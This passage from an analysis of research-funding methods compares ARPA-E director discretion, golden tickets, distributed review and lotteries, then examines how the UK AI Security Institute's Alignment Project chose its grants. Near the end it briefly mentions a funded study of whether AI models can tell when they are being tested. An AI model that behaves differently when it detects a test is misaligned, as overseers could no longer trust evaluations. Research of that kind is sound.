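None of these differences is statistically significant, and Goldstein and Kearney conclude that the promoted projects performed equally well. But with only 165 projects, the ranges are wide. The data are consistent with promoted projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to produce a patent application. The researchers also found that projects with a low minimum score were 14 points less likely to produce one. Harsh critics may sometimes have been right, but with 15 comparisons, this result could easily be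 due to chance.

The study also followed projects for at most six years, and a new energy technology can take decades to reach the market. It was also too small to show whether promoted projects were more likely to produce the rare successes that matter most. If promoted projects had a 2% chance of transforming an industry and the others had a 1% chance, the 91 promoted projects would produce about two such successes and the other 74 about one, which is too small a difference to distinguish from luck.

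Like the studies of NIH's scores, even a larger study of this kind would have no results for rejected proposals, so it could not compare the promoted projects with the high-scoring ones they displaced. The other funded projects are a poor substitute because they had the director's support as well as high scores. If they did no better than the promoted projects, high scores added little once a director had approved a project, but the comparison would not show what the director's approval added.

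Academic journals come closer to a fair test, because rejected papers can still be cited. Clancy describes a study by the economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna of nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Among papers with similar reviews, those that editors sent back for revision went on to receive many more citations than those they rejected. Publication in a leading journal explained at most half of the gap. The editors apparently saw something that the reviewers' recommendations did not reflect. But they were judging written papers, which is much easier than judging research that nobody has done yet.

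### Cutting and extending projects

A programme director can correct some bad choices after projects begin. ARPA-E's directors reviewed each project every quarter and rated it green if on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it might not recover. According to the National Academies, 55% of these ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. Directors could make a target easier if it had proved unrealistic, or harder if a team had met it too easily.

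In theory, the power to stop projects makes it cheaper to take risks. Suppose a director has $30 million for projects that cost $3 million each and have a 10% chance of success. The director can fund ten, with a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose the director can recognise six in ten projects as failures after spending $1 million on each. Stopping those lowers the average cost to $1.8 million, so the budget covers 16 projects and the chance of at least one success rises to 81%.

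ARPA-E seldom used the power in this way. It ended only 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. At that rate, the director in the example could still afford only ten projects. On average, the agency added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its length. The threat of termination may still have made teams work harder, and extra money for promising work can be as useful as savings on bad work.

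*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) examined these changes more closely. It found that staff altered projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney see this as evidence that active management limits the risk of a bold portfolio. Staff may have picked out the weaker projects, but the cuts themselves could also have caused some of the difference. A team that unexpectedly loses half its budget may have to abandon work that a team with a small budget from the start would never have begun.

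Projects often lasted nearly as long as a programme director's term, so 70% had at least one change of director. The National Academies found no sign that this hurt the projects, even though the new directors had not chosen them.

Decisions made above the programme director can also disrupt projects. In 2018 GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that the Department of Energy had checked its awards against the administration's priorities. The check delayed projects that ARPA-E had already selected and made it difficult for teams to keep or hire staff. President Trump's 2025 order requires agencies to make a similar check before they issue grants. The department has also moved to cancel $7.5 billion of clean energy projects, although *Six Months Later*, a 2026 update from the environmental group NRDC, counted final decisions on only 30 of them, worth $967 million. A programme director may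 therefore be unable to protect a project even if it meets its milestones.

### The dependence on whom the agency hires

When one person chooses a whole programme, their blind spots affect every project in it. Azoulay and colleagues call this the "dark side of discretion". A poor director can do more damage than a poor reviewer, who gives only one of the scores on a few proposals. The director can choose the wrong problem and waste a budget of $30 million or more.

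ARPA-E found its directors mainly by word of mouth. A National Academies committee examined the backgrounds of 32 of them. All had research doctorates, and they came from both universities and industry, but 29 were men. The committee could not tell whether the imbalance came from the supply of qualified candidates or a fault in the agency's recruitment. Recruiting through personal networks also probably leads new directors to share their predecessors' ideas about which technologies are promising, though nobody seems to have measured this at ARPA-E.

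Directors may have differed a good deal in how they used their freedom. In an earlier version of the analysis, done for the National Academies, Goldstein and Kearney found that the share of projects that would have missed the cutoff ranged from about 30% in some programmes to 91% in another. Some directors said they wanted a mix of safe and risky projects, while others wanted only risky ones. But most programmes had only 10 or 15 projects, so chance alone could produce much of the variation in these shares.

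Clancy suggests that some people may have an unusual talent for spotting good research, as some do for forecasting. If so, a funder could gain a lot by finding them. But three-year terms make them hard to find. A new director has usually never run such a programme and leaves before its results are clear, so the agency cannot learn who has the talent in time to keep them. The short term frees directors from playing safe, and it also means that a failed programme may not harm their next career move.

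ARPA-E reduced its dependence on any one director in several ways. Colleagues challenged each programme before it began, outside experts reviewed the proposals, and the head of the agency had to approve the choices. About a third of the agency's money went to open calls, which let researchers propose ideas that no director had thought of. But only about 2% of concept papers for open calls led to an award, compared with 11% for targeted programmes.

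### Successes chosen after the fact

Supporters of the ARPA model usually point to the internet and GPS, which both grew out of DARPA-funded research. These successes could make up for a great many failures. But they are also why people study DARPA, and any large funder looks good if we consider only its best projects. To judge DARPA's choices, we would need to know about all the projects it funded and what other methods would have chosen with the same money. Azoulay and colleagues knew of only one pair of academic researchers who had ever had access to the agency's internal archives.

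DARPA also worked differently at the time of its famous successes than it did when ARPA-E copied it. In the 1960s, the agency issued broad calls and funded people it trusted. Strict go/no-go reviews came later, under directors who served in the 1970s and 2000s. The internet's success may therefore support letting a talented manager choose projects, but it is weak evidence for quarterly ratings and milestones.

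ARPA-E itself had no success on that scale by 2018, though Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that start-ups with ARPA-E funding produced patents at twice the rate of comparable companies after their awards. Good choices might explain this, but so might the money or the agency's help. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, found that ARPA-E had had limited success in helping inventors turn a proven concept into a commercial product, and blamed this partly on its awards, which at $3–4 million were too small to pay for scaling up.

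The less successful imitators of DARPA get little attention. In 2002 Congress created HSARPA to fund revolutionary technology for homeland security. Its budget in 2007 was $38 million, compared with $3.1 billion for DARPA, and its parent department limited it to conventional projects of moderate risk. HSARPA never had the independence that the DARPA model requires, as the model's defenders can fairly point out. But a lack of independence is one of the main ways a new ARPA can fail, and we miss it if we count only the agencies that kept theirs.

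## What happens when one reviewer, the applicants or a lottery decides?

Besides handing a whole programme to one director, a funder that distrusts panel consensus can let each reviewer overrule the panel once (a "golden ticket"), ask the applicants to assess one another, or choose at random among the proposals that reviewers consider good enough. Funders have mostly judged these rules by speed, workload and fairness. A simulation has also used later citations to assess golden tickets. But nobody appears to have published a comparison between the research that any of these rules selected and the research that a panel would have chosen instead.

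### One reviewer's golden ticket

The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, has used golden tickets since 2017 in a programme for untested ideas. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three members of a 21-person international panel rate each anonymous proposal independently. The members have no ties to Danish research institutions and never meet. Each can cast one "decisive vote". The foundation ranks the fundable proposals by the panel's ratings, screens the applicants' CVs, and tries to fund every proposal that received a decisive vote.

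NSF has considered the idea since at least 2023, when the head of its technology directorate, Erwin Gianchandani, described it to Science|Business. He said that a ticket would let reviewers depart from the ranking, as programme officers already could. By July 2026 the directorate was running a pilot, according to a summary of a White House report by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In September, Stone announced that NSF would experiment with golden tickets, distributed review and new measures of novelty. Stone hopes that tickets will bring out ideas "too divisive for committee consensus" and attract better reviewers by trusting their judgement. But an NSF ticket probably cannot guarantee an award, because every project must still meet a standard of rigour and pass the final review that President Trump's 2025 order requires.

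According to Science|Business, Villum found that a sizable share of its winners would have lost under a consensus panel. So the scheme changes who wins, though its anonymous proposals may also have contributed. Nobody has shown that the changes were improvements.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the assumption behind the golden ticket, that one reviewer's enthusiasm contains information that the average score hides. Funders rarely know what became of the proposals they rejected, so Wang used 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang simulated several rules for accepting some of these papers, each adding 10% to the number accepted each year. One rule looked for a lone enthusiast by choosing the papers with the largest gap between their best and second-best scores, after adjusting for the average. Another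 chose the papers with the best average scores.

After two years, the papers with the highest average review scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations (plausibly 4 to 11) than those that only one reviewer strongly favoured. The papers with one strong supporter did about as well as a random draw from all the rejected papers. A likely explanation is that each score reflects both the paper's quality and the reviewer's error, and a score far above the rest is often high because of error.

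This fits what ARPA-E's programme directors did. They wanted a proposal to have a champion, but they also tended to agree with its middle score. In Wang's data, choosing papers by their highest score alone worked almost as well as choosing by the average, but the highest score's advantage vanished after adjusting for the average. Wang's test is also weak evidence about proposal B from the earlier example, which scored 5, 5 and 1, because two reviewers loved it rather than one. A rule favouring any kind of disagreement, including a single hostile reviewer, did about 3 points better than the rule favouring lone enthusiasts, but it did not clearly beat a lottery either.

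Real golden tickets might do better than simulated ones, because a reviewer who has only one must think hard about where to use it and may know something that the score doesn't show. Wang could trace later citations for only 70% of the rejected papers, and measured average citations, whereas supporters of golden tickets hope for a few extraordinary successes. Still, NSF would need a reason to prefer tickets to funding the next proposals on its list, which would require no new procedure. NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, like its drug abuse institute, once used stimulus money to fund applications that had missed the cutoff. Wang reports no clear difference in citations per dollar between these 165 R01 grants and 458 that had met the cutoff.

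Feliciani (2026) explains in *Wildcard in the review panel* that the timing of the vote creates a further problem. Reviewers who use their tickets before they know their colleagues' opinions, as at Villum, may waste them on proposals that would have won anyway. Waiting until after the discussion can avoid this, but reviewers may then no longer dare to back a project that everyone else dislikes. Some may also use the ticket for a friend or a favourite theory. Anonymous proposals make it harder to favour a friend, but not a theory. Feliciani suggests asking reviewers to justify their choice in writing and explain why they expect the panel to reject the proposal.

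The number of tickets also has to be limited. Wang found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals in a Swiss competition had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line, so most panels would have plenty of candidates. If a panel has ten members and can fund eight proposals, giving each member one ticket would be enough to use up the budget.

### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed review, each applicant must assess some of the other applications to the same call. The method began in astronomy as a way to share out telescope time, according to Wonkhe's *A new model moves research in a more democratic direction*. Britain now uses it to share out computing time on its AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers.

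The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, updated in June 2026, requires each applicant to review up to five other applications within three to four weeks. Reviewers give each application one to five stars and write comments, preferably of at least 250 words. They consider how ambitious or novel the proposed work is, how credible its expected results are, and whether it depends on more computing power. Applicants receive the comments unedited but do not learn who wrote them.

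Applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals. To discourage this, the organisers reject the application of anyone who gives consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores. They also reject the application of anyone who misses the deadline. They look for obvious conflicts of interest when assigning reviews, and applicants who declare a further conflict will probably receive a different application to review.

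An applicant who acts alone in marking down rivals gains little in a large competition. Suppose 100 applicants compete for 20 awards, and one of them gives low scores to all five proposals they review. On average, one of the five would otherwise have won. If the low score knocks it out, its award goes to the proposal in 21st place, so the reviewer benefits only if that proposal is their own. In a competition with ten applicants, the same person would review five of their nine rivals, so small research fields are more exposed to this kind of sabotage.

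The penalty probably works better against crude sabotage than subtle sabotage. An applicant who gives every strong rival three stars, with plausible comments, will not look dishonest. Honest reviewers may also avoid low scores for fear of having their own application disqualified, which would make it harder to tell good proposals from weak ones.

Some stricter safeguards remove the incentive. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes "impartial" rules, under which nothing an applicant reports can affect whether that applicant wins. The simplest version divides the applicants into groups. For example, 100 applicants for 20 awards could be split into two groups of 50. Each group reviews the other's proposals, and the best ten in each group win, so applicants compete only against people whose proposals they did not review. But if 14 of the best 20 proposals are in one group, four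 of them lose. Other impartial rules avoid fixed groups, and one selects proposals rated nearly as highly as those chosen without a safeguard.

None of this stops two applicants in different groups from agreeing to praise each other. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* cites an analysis of an earlier NSF pilot. The analysis concluded that even two colluding applicants could do significant harm, and that the pilot's process favoured uncontroversial proposals. Unlike the British guidance, the pilot rewarded reviewers for agreeing with one another, so an applicant who admired a strange proposal but expected others to dislike it had a reason to mark it down.

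In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, tested distributed review on about 140 proposals in the humanities and social sciences. A conventional panel assessed the same proposals, and the foundation committed to funding those chosen by either route, according to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*. The two sets of winners overlapped only partly, as the evaluators report in Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025). Two ordinary panels would also have disagreed about many proposals, so the partial overlap does not count against the applicants' judgement. The foundation found distributed review much faster and less work for each reviewer, but it does not expect applicants to replace panels completely.

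UKRI has also tried the method and plans to use it more widely. Its trial more than halved review time and increased participation among reviewers, according to *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, a report from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work. Higher participation is to be expected if applicants who refuse to review lose their own chance of an award. The method doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of work. If 100 applicants write five reviews each, they produce 500, whereas a funder that asks for three outside reviews per proposal needs 300. Most of the time saved comes from not having to find reviewers and convene a panel.

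### Drawing lots among fundable proposals

Conventional review already depends a good deal on luck. Wang cites an Australian study in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have been rejected with different reviewers. A partial lottery makes the role of luck explicit and saves reviewers from ranking proposals they can hardly tell apart.

Funders differ in how much they decide by lottery. NERC, the part of UKRI that funds environmental science, introduced a grant scheme in 2023 in which it may draw lots among proposals that are highly competitive but below the top tier (NERC, 2025). The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, enters every application that meets its quality threshold into a lottery. Its grants are worth up to £10,000 and are partly government-funded.

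A draw may decide few of the awards, as in a small trial at the University of Leeds. *A partially randomised approach to internal funding allocation* (Davies and Ingram, 2023) describes how the university distributed public money for projects to improve its research culture. Pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each proposal, such as whether its methods were appropriate. Of 26 new proposals, 14 failed. Six passed on every question, and the university funded them all. The other six each had a single "no", so the university put them in random order and funded the first, which used up the budget.

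Leeds needed 14 reviewers, down from 20 for a similar number of applications the year before, and incomplete reviews fell from 15 to none. The simpler questions probably contributed more to this than the draw, because the earlier reviewers had to score ten criteria and then attend a full panel meeting.

A lottery can also attract more applications, and assessing them can use up the time it saves. Davies and Ingram report that applications to the British Academy's scheme rose by 32% after it introduced the draw. Assessors would have had to spend about a quarter less time on each application to keep their total workload the same. Applicants have mixed views of lotteries. At Leeds, three of the 12 who answered a survey said the lottery had affected their decision to apply, and all three found it off-putting. In New Zealand, where the Health Research Council uses a ballot for one scheme, applicants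 favoured it by about two to one.

The clearest change at the British Academy is in who applies and wins. Over four rounds, non-white scholars' share of applications rose from 25% to 35%, and their share of awards rose from 19% to 34%, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*. These figures imply that non-white applicants were initially about 70% as likely to win as others. If that gap had remained, their larger share of applications would have raised their share of awards to only about 27%. The rest of the increase came from the gap almost closing.

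The draw may not have closed the gap by itself. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding* reports an analysis of the academy's earlier rounds, which found that random choice would have made no difference to the winners' ethnicity, gender, institution or region. If so, the gap probably arose before the final choice, and either who applied or how assessors judged quality must have changed. The trial had no comparison group, so wider changes in British universities could also have played a part.

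### What chance cannot bring back

A lottery removes the influence of reviewers' preferences only among the proposals that enter the draw. Suppose 100 proposals include ten unusual ones, and reviewers pass half of the ordinary proposals but only one of the unusual ones. The draw then contains 45 ordinary proposals and one unusual one. With 20 awards, the unusual proposal in the draw has a 43% chance of winning, and the other nine have no chance. If reviewers had passed half of the unusual proposals too, the draw would have funded two of them on average.

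The threshold at Leeds could easily have had this effect. Reviewers had to reject any proposal whose aims were not clear and achievable in the time available, which is a difficult test for an early-stage idea. NERC limits how many applications universities can submit, so most go through an internal selection first, where a bold idea may be rejected before any NERC reviewer sees it.

A lottery cannot correct an unbalanced set of applicants either. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) found a small gap in success rates between men and women in the Villum programme, even though reviewers did not know who had applied. The researchers traced the gap to differences between disciplines and a shortage of highly experienced women among the applicants.

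Applicants and reviewers can also manipulate which proposals enter the draw. If each entry has a 20% chance, a laboratory with three entries has a 49% chance of winning at least once, so funders may need to limit applications. One Leeds reviewer noticed that passing more proposals reduced each one's chance, which gives a reviewer with a favourite a reason to fail the others. After the draw, the Leeds team checked the winners' diversity and would have drawn again if the results had looked biased. Unless a funder decides in advance what would justify a second draw, staff could keep drawing until they liked the result.

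There is little evidence on whether lotteries lead to better research. The Volkswagen Foundation began awarding some grants for daring ideas by lot in 2017. Three years later, an interim assessment found it was too early to say whether this produced more breakthroughs, according to Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* (2020). Recipients said the lottery supported risky research, but they had benefited from it. In Wang's simulation, the papers with the best averages ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than papers drawn at random. The random draw included the worst of the rejected papers, so the result does not show how a lottery among good proposals would perform.

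### How NSF could test the rules

NSF said in August 2026 that it would assess whether new review methods improve the quality and ambition of research, which would go further than most earlier trials. In September it announced an Office of Metascience to run such experiments, and in October it promised that the office would share its findings. The promise matters because rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding* described the existing golden-ticket pilot as private and warned that its results might never become public. Stafford (2025), who helped to evaluate the Volkswagen Foundation's distributed review, argues that researchers running a proper experiment must design it to identify causes, specify the main outcome in advance, and publish the results whatever they are.

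Lotteries are the easiest of the three rules to study, because winners and losers differ only by chance. A funder can measure how much a grant helps by following both groups. To find out whether reviewers choose better than chance, it could randomly split its fundable proposals into two halves, fund the highest-ranked proposals in one half and draw lots in the other.

Golden tickets will take longer to evaluate, since few projects win funding only because of one. Suppose 5% of ordinary runners-up would lead to a major advance, compared with 10% of projects chosen by ticket. NSF would need about 430 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 ticket projects a year, funding enough of them would take almost nine years. Gianchandani wanted to begin with research close to the market because he expected that judging tickets in basic research could take another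 15 to 20 years.

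## How have review panels allocated public money for AI safety research?

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, announced grants for 60 AI alignment projects under a programme called the Alignment Project. Expert reviewers and a board assessed the final proposals, as in an ordinary panel competition. Under the published rules, the institute's own researchers decided which applications reached that stage, and only about one in eight did.

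### The first round, step by step

The institute opened the competition on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of public, philanthropic and corporate funders. That was a lot of money for the field. Open Philanthropy, its largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and £15 million was about $20 million. (ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, at £59 million, was larger still.)

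Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed up to 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Applicants listed up to five pieces of relevant earlier work. UK AISI did not ask for preliminary results on the form. This helps early-stage ideas a good deal, given how harshly reviewers in Gallo and Schmaling's experiment treated proposals without pilot studies.

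The institute assessed these short applications against five criteria.

| Criterion | What the applicant had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the programme's aims |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives and methods, and a realistic budget and timetable |
| Innovation | Originality beyond incremental improvements |
| Actionability | Clear, tangible outputs and a route to practical use |
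| Team | The expertise and track record to deliver, at a reasonable cost |

Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a research sponsor, an expert the institute assigned to help improve the proposal. The guidance allowed four weeks for this. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a panel independent of the sponsors would then review the full applications and make recommendations, and a selection board would decide. The institute had already used a two-stage process with research sponsors in its Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, as UK AISI's *Grants* explains.

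### Most rejections came before the panel

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. An earlier UK AISI programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, offered up to £200,000 per project for research on protecting infrastructure and society from AI-related risks. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes how two parts of UKRI ran the review for these grants.

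| | Alignment Project | Systemic AI Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | More than 300 |
| Who chose the shortlist | The institute's research sponsors | More than 150 external reviewers |
| Shortlisted | 101 (13% of applications) | 82 (27% of applications) |
| Funded | 60 (59% of the shortlist) | 20 (24% of the shortlist) |
| Overall success rate | 7.5% | 6.7% |

The percentages are slightly too high, since both programmes reported only a minimum number of applications. Applicants had about the same overall chance of winning a grant in each programme. But in the Alignment Project, about 94% of rejections came at the first stage, where the institute's researchers judged about 1,200 words per proposal, and more than half of the shortlisted proposals won funding. In the systemic programme, outside reviewers made the first cut and shortlisted four proposals for every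 grant, which left the expert panel and the institute many more decisions to make.

The Alignment Project therefore relies more on staff choice than its final panel suggests. ARPA-E also turned away most applicants at the concept-paper stage, but outside experts scored the papers first.

The size of the fund also affected how selective the final stage was. By February 2026, new partners had increased the fund from £15 million to £27 million. If all of that went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have funded only about 33 projects, or about a third of the shortlisted proposals. Nearly half of the winners may therefore have received grants only because more money arrived after they applied.

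The 60 projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This may reflect where most of the applications came from, or the criteria may have favoured countries with strong AI safety groups. A count of applications by country would help show which.

### What the criteria ask of an untested idea

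A proposal had to pass all five criteria, so exceptional originality could not make up for an uncertain plan, as it might have if the institute had averaged its marks. For example, if the criteria were independent, a conventional proposal with an 80% chance of passing each one would have a 33% chance of passing all five. An exploratory proposal with the same chance on three criteria, but only a 50% chance on each of feasibility and actionability, would have a 13% chance.

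The institute may have applied the rule less strictly than this. When applicants asked which criteria mattered most, UK AISI replied that it would evaluate expressions of interest "holistically". It said the proposals most likely to be shortlisted would clearly show relevance, feasibility and practical impact, while also being sound and novel. Under a holistic judgement, a strength on one criterion can offset a weakness on another, which is not possible if a proposal must pass all five. Applicants could not know which approach their reader would take.

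Actionability looks like the hardest criterion for exploratory work to meet. UK AISI's *How to apply* says outputs should be able to contribute to real-world applications, policy recommendations or the development of safe systems, and applicants should consider the needs of industry or regulators. A mathematician testing whether a definition of "deception" makes sense for a language model may not know who would use it.

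The criterion is easier to meet than it sounds, because the institute accepts research papers and experiments as deliverables. It also told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits. The mathematician could promise a paper that tests the definition, which would be a tangible output even if the definition failed. It is harder to describe a convincing route to practical use before anyone knows whether the idea works.

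The payment terms could constrain exploratory work more than the criteria do. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones. If a team cannot complete a project, the funders may, after a review, end the grant or ask for some of the money back, unless the team has valid reasons. A failed hypothesis would presumably count as a valid reason. But a researcher who realises in the third month that a different question is more interesting must renegotiate the plan or carry on with the old one. Payment in arrears is also difficult for a small non-profit that has to pay salaries before the grant money arrives, though the institute may make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

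Some of the funded projects have uncertain outcomes. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a method of training AI models whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They want to find out whether this makes the result of training easier to predict, and then whether developers could use that predictability to make models safer. Either step could fail. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT lead another project, which applies the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Among other things, they are studying what happens when a designer can deliberately make an AI system forget things, which has no close equivalent in human institutions.

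The institute picked these examples to show its range, so they may not be typical. They suggest that the process can support established researchers who bring methods from another field. Such researchers also produced many of the successes among NSF's early exploratory grants. Newcomers without a track record probably had a harder time. The institute welcomed applications from independent researchers, but it told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of relevant expertise and completed work.

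### How a sponsor can change a proposal

A sponsor can help an applicant improve an unfamiliar idea before reviewers score it. For example, an economist may have a good model of how an AI system would respond to incentives but not know which assumptions alignment researchers would reject. Reviewers in an ordinary competition would point out those assumptions and lower the score, but a sponsor can do so while the economist still has time to change the model. Sponsors also advise on methods, risks and budgets, and check the proposal before the applicant submits it.

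The same advice can make a proposal more conventional. Suppose a researcher wants to study how the goals of a learning system change over time, without assuming that the system is a language model. A sponsor might suggest testing the theory on an existing language model, which would make the project more feasible and its results easier to use. But this change might also turn a general theory into one more experiment on current models. The researcher has good reason to accept it, because the sponsor knows what the institute wants and may oversee the project if it is funded.

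This pull would be towards the institute's priorities, which differ from the field's. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute said it had deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community underrates. It also acknowledged that its list of research questions was more detailed in areas where its teams or their collaborators had worked. Many of the alignment questions concerned scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check), particularly debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors. Proposals outside the listed problems were eligible, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* referred applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. But sponsors can give the most specific help on subjects they know, so a proposal on debate probably benefited more from its four weeks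 than one on an unlisted topic.

The institute barred sponsors from the final panel to prevent "advocacy bias". This was sensible, because someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will want it to win. But it also meant that the person who understood an odd proposal best was absent when the panel judged it. Unlike ARPA-E's programme directors, who could argue for the proposals they liked, an Alignment Project sponsor had to put the whole case into the written application.

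The institute could fairly easily find out how sponsors change proposals. It could give independent readers the first and final versions of the shortlisted projects, in random order, and ask them to rate each one's clarity and originality. If the final versions were clearer and no less original, other funders would have a good reason to copy the method. If the proposals had also become more alike, the institute could tell its sponsors to help only with the plan and not to change the aims.

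### Too few reviewers without a conflict

The number of applications helps explain why staff screened them. Three outside reviews of each of 800 applications would have required 2,400 reviews, or 16 per person even with 150 reviewers, as in the systemic programme. Three reviews of each of the 101 shortlisted proposals came to only about 300, or two per person.

Alignment research also has fewer specialists who can review proposals, and many of them have a stake in the outcome. Resolution, a non-profit founded in 2026, notes in its launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, that a shortage of experienced researchers already makes it hard to put new funding to use. The people who could lead new groups are largely the same people who could review proposals for them, and many of them apply when a funder opens a large competition.

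The number of available reviewers depends on what the funder counts as a conflict of interest. A rule against judging a colleague's proposal excludes each reviewer from only a few applications, while a rule against judging competitors excludes everyone who has applied. In a hypothetical speciality with 40 qualified people, of whom 25 are on an application and another eight work for one of the funders, the stricter rule would leave seven reviewers. If 12 shortlisted proposals each needed three reviews, those seven people would have to write about five each, and their shared tastes would influence the whole speciality.

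A funder can instead recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields. This may reduce accuracy less than expected, since in other subjects, expert reviewers did not agree with each other more often than non-experts did. But in alignment, reviewers from outside the field are better at judging whether a project will work than whether it matters. A cryptographer, for example, can check whether a proof about two debating AI systems is correct, but may not know whether its assumptions hold for any system that a company would build.

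UK AISI's published rules on conflicts of interest are short. Besides keeping sponsors off the panel, it said it would consider conflicts from the first review of expressions of interest onwards, but it did not define a conflict or say when a reviewer had to withdraw. The panel was to be "independent of the Research Sponsors", though not necessarily of the institute, and the announcement of the winners did not name the panel's members. NSF's rule for its Ideas Labs, which keeps panellists out of the projects they assess, is much more specific.

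### What the funders could decide

By 2026 the coalition had 16 members, including the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The guidance allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore, in principle, fund projects that suited its plans, even though applicants had written their applications to meet the five published criteria.

OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) did not influence the existing selection process and only allowed the programme to fund more projects that had already passed expert review. At the average grant size, that would be about 12 projects. The timing makes the statement more believable, because OpenAI was not a coalition member when applicants wrote their expressions of interest, so they had no reason to tailor them to the company. They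 did know about Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which had joined at the start and which OpenAI's statement does not cover. In a later round, applicants would know about all three companies.

OpenAI also argued that independent teams should pursue theoretical and exploratory ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. The criteria partly discourage this, since applicants are asked to consider the needs of industry.

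Separate scoring by funders could help unusual ideas. Suppose an odd proposal has a 15% chance of persuading any one funder. If four funders judge it independently, it has a 48% chance of persuading at least one, but if they pool their money and rely on a single panel, the chance stays at 15%. A coalition saves applicants from writing four applications and funders from finding four sets of reviewers, but proposals lose those extra chances. Letting each funder use its own criteria restores some of them, though only for proposals that the institute has already shortlisted.

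### Yoshua Bengio and the advisory board

One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. LawZero is developing a system it calls Scientist AI, in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. LawZero's project also tracks where web information comes from and how trustworthy it is.

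Whether the grant raises a serious conflict depends on what the advisory board does, and official descriptions of its role differ. UK AISI says the advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the programme. The launch announcement, quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board for AI Security Institute’s Alignment* (2025), also used "guided", while the government's February 2026 press release said the board "led" the project. The application rules are more informative because they list who acts at each stage. Under these rules, the sponsors, the panel and the selection board make decisions, but the advisers do not.

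On this evidence, Bengio had no formal part in LawZero's award, and nothing published suggests an informal one. The board could still have helped LawZero indirectly. If advisers shape the research priorities and proposals are judged partly on relevance to them, an adviser's organisation is likely to propose work that fits. This could happen without anyone behaving improperly, and it would equally help other applicants who share the advisers' views.

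Similar questions arise about Zico Kolter, another adviser, who is also on OpenAI's board. Kolter became an adviser before OpenAI made its contribution, so the contribution cannot have secured him the seat. Barring advisers' organisations from applying would remove any doubt, but the programme could then no longer get both expert advice and proposals from the same leading groups. A less restrictive safeguard would be to publish whether advisers saw any applications and who withdrew from which decisions.

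### American and Canadian programmes

NSF launched the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023, using its own money and Open Philanthropy's. It put the proposals through its ordinary merit review, so outside experts assessed them from the beginning. Applicants had no sponsor to help them adapt an idea from another field.

NSF's call also defined safety research more tightly, excluding projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its general performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. This kept researchers from relabelling ordinary AI work as safety research, a risk whenever a funder puts new money into a popular subject. But the call sought systems whose safety could be ensured with high confidence. A researcher with a half-formed idea would find it harder to promise NSF such a system than to promise the Alignment Project a paper.

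Canada has supported AI safety research partly through the British competition. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a research organisation that runs the institute's research programme, joined the coalition. Canada has few alignment specialists, so joining avoids some of the trouble of finding reviewers without conflicts of interest. It also makes Canada's separate grants more valuable to applicants the British process rejects, provided that different people judge the applications.

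### A late decision and no second round

The institute planned to decide on the expressions of interest by 17 September 2025, a week after the deadline, and to give final decisions between 5 and 19 November. It announced the winners on 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned date. Some winners knew earlier; the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research institute, announced on 10 February that it had won a two-year grant to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them.

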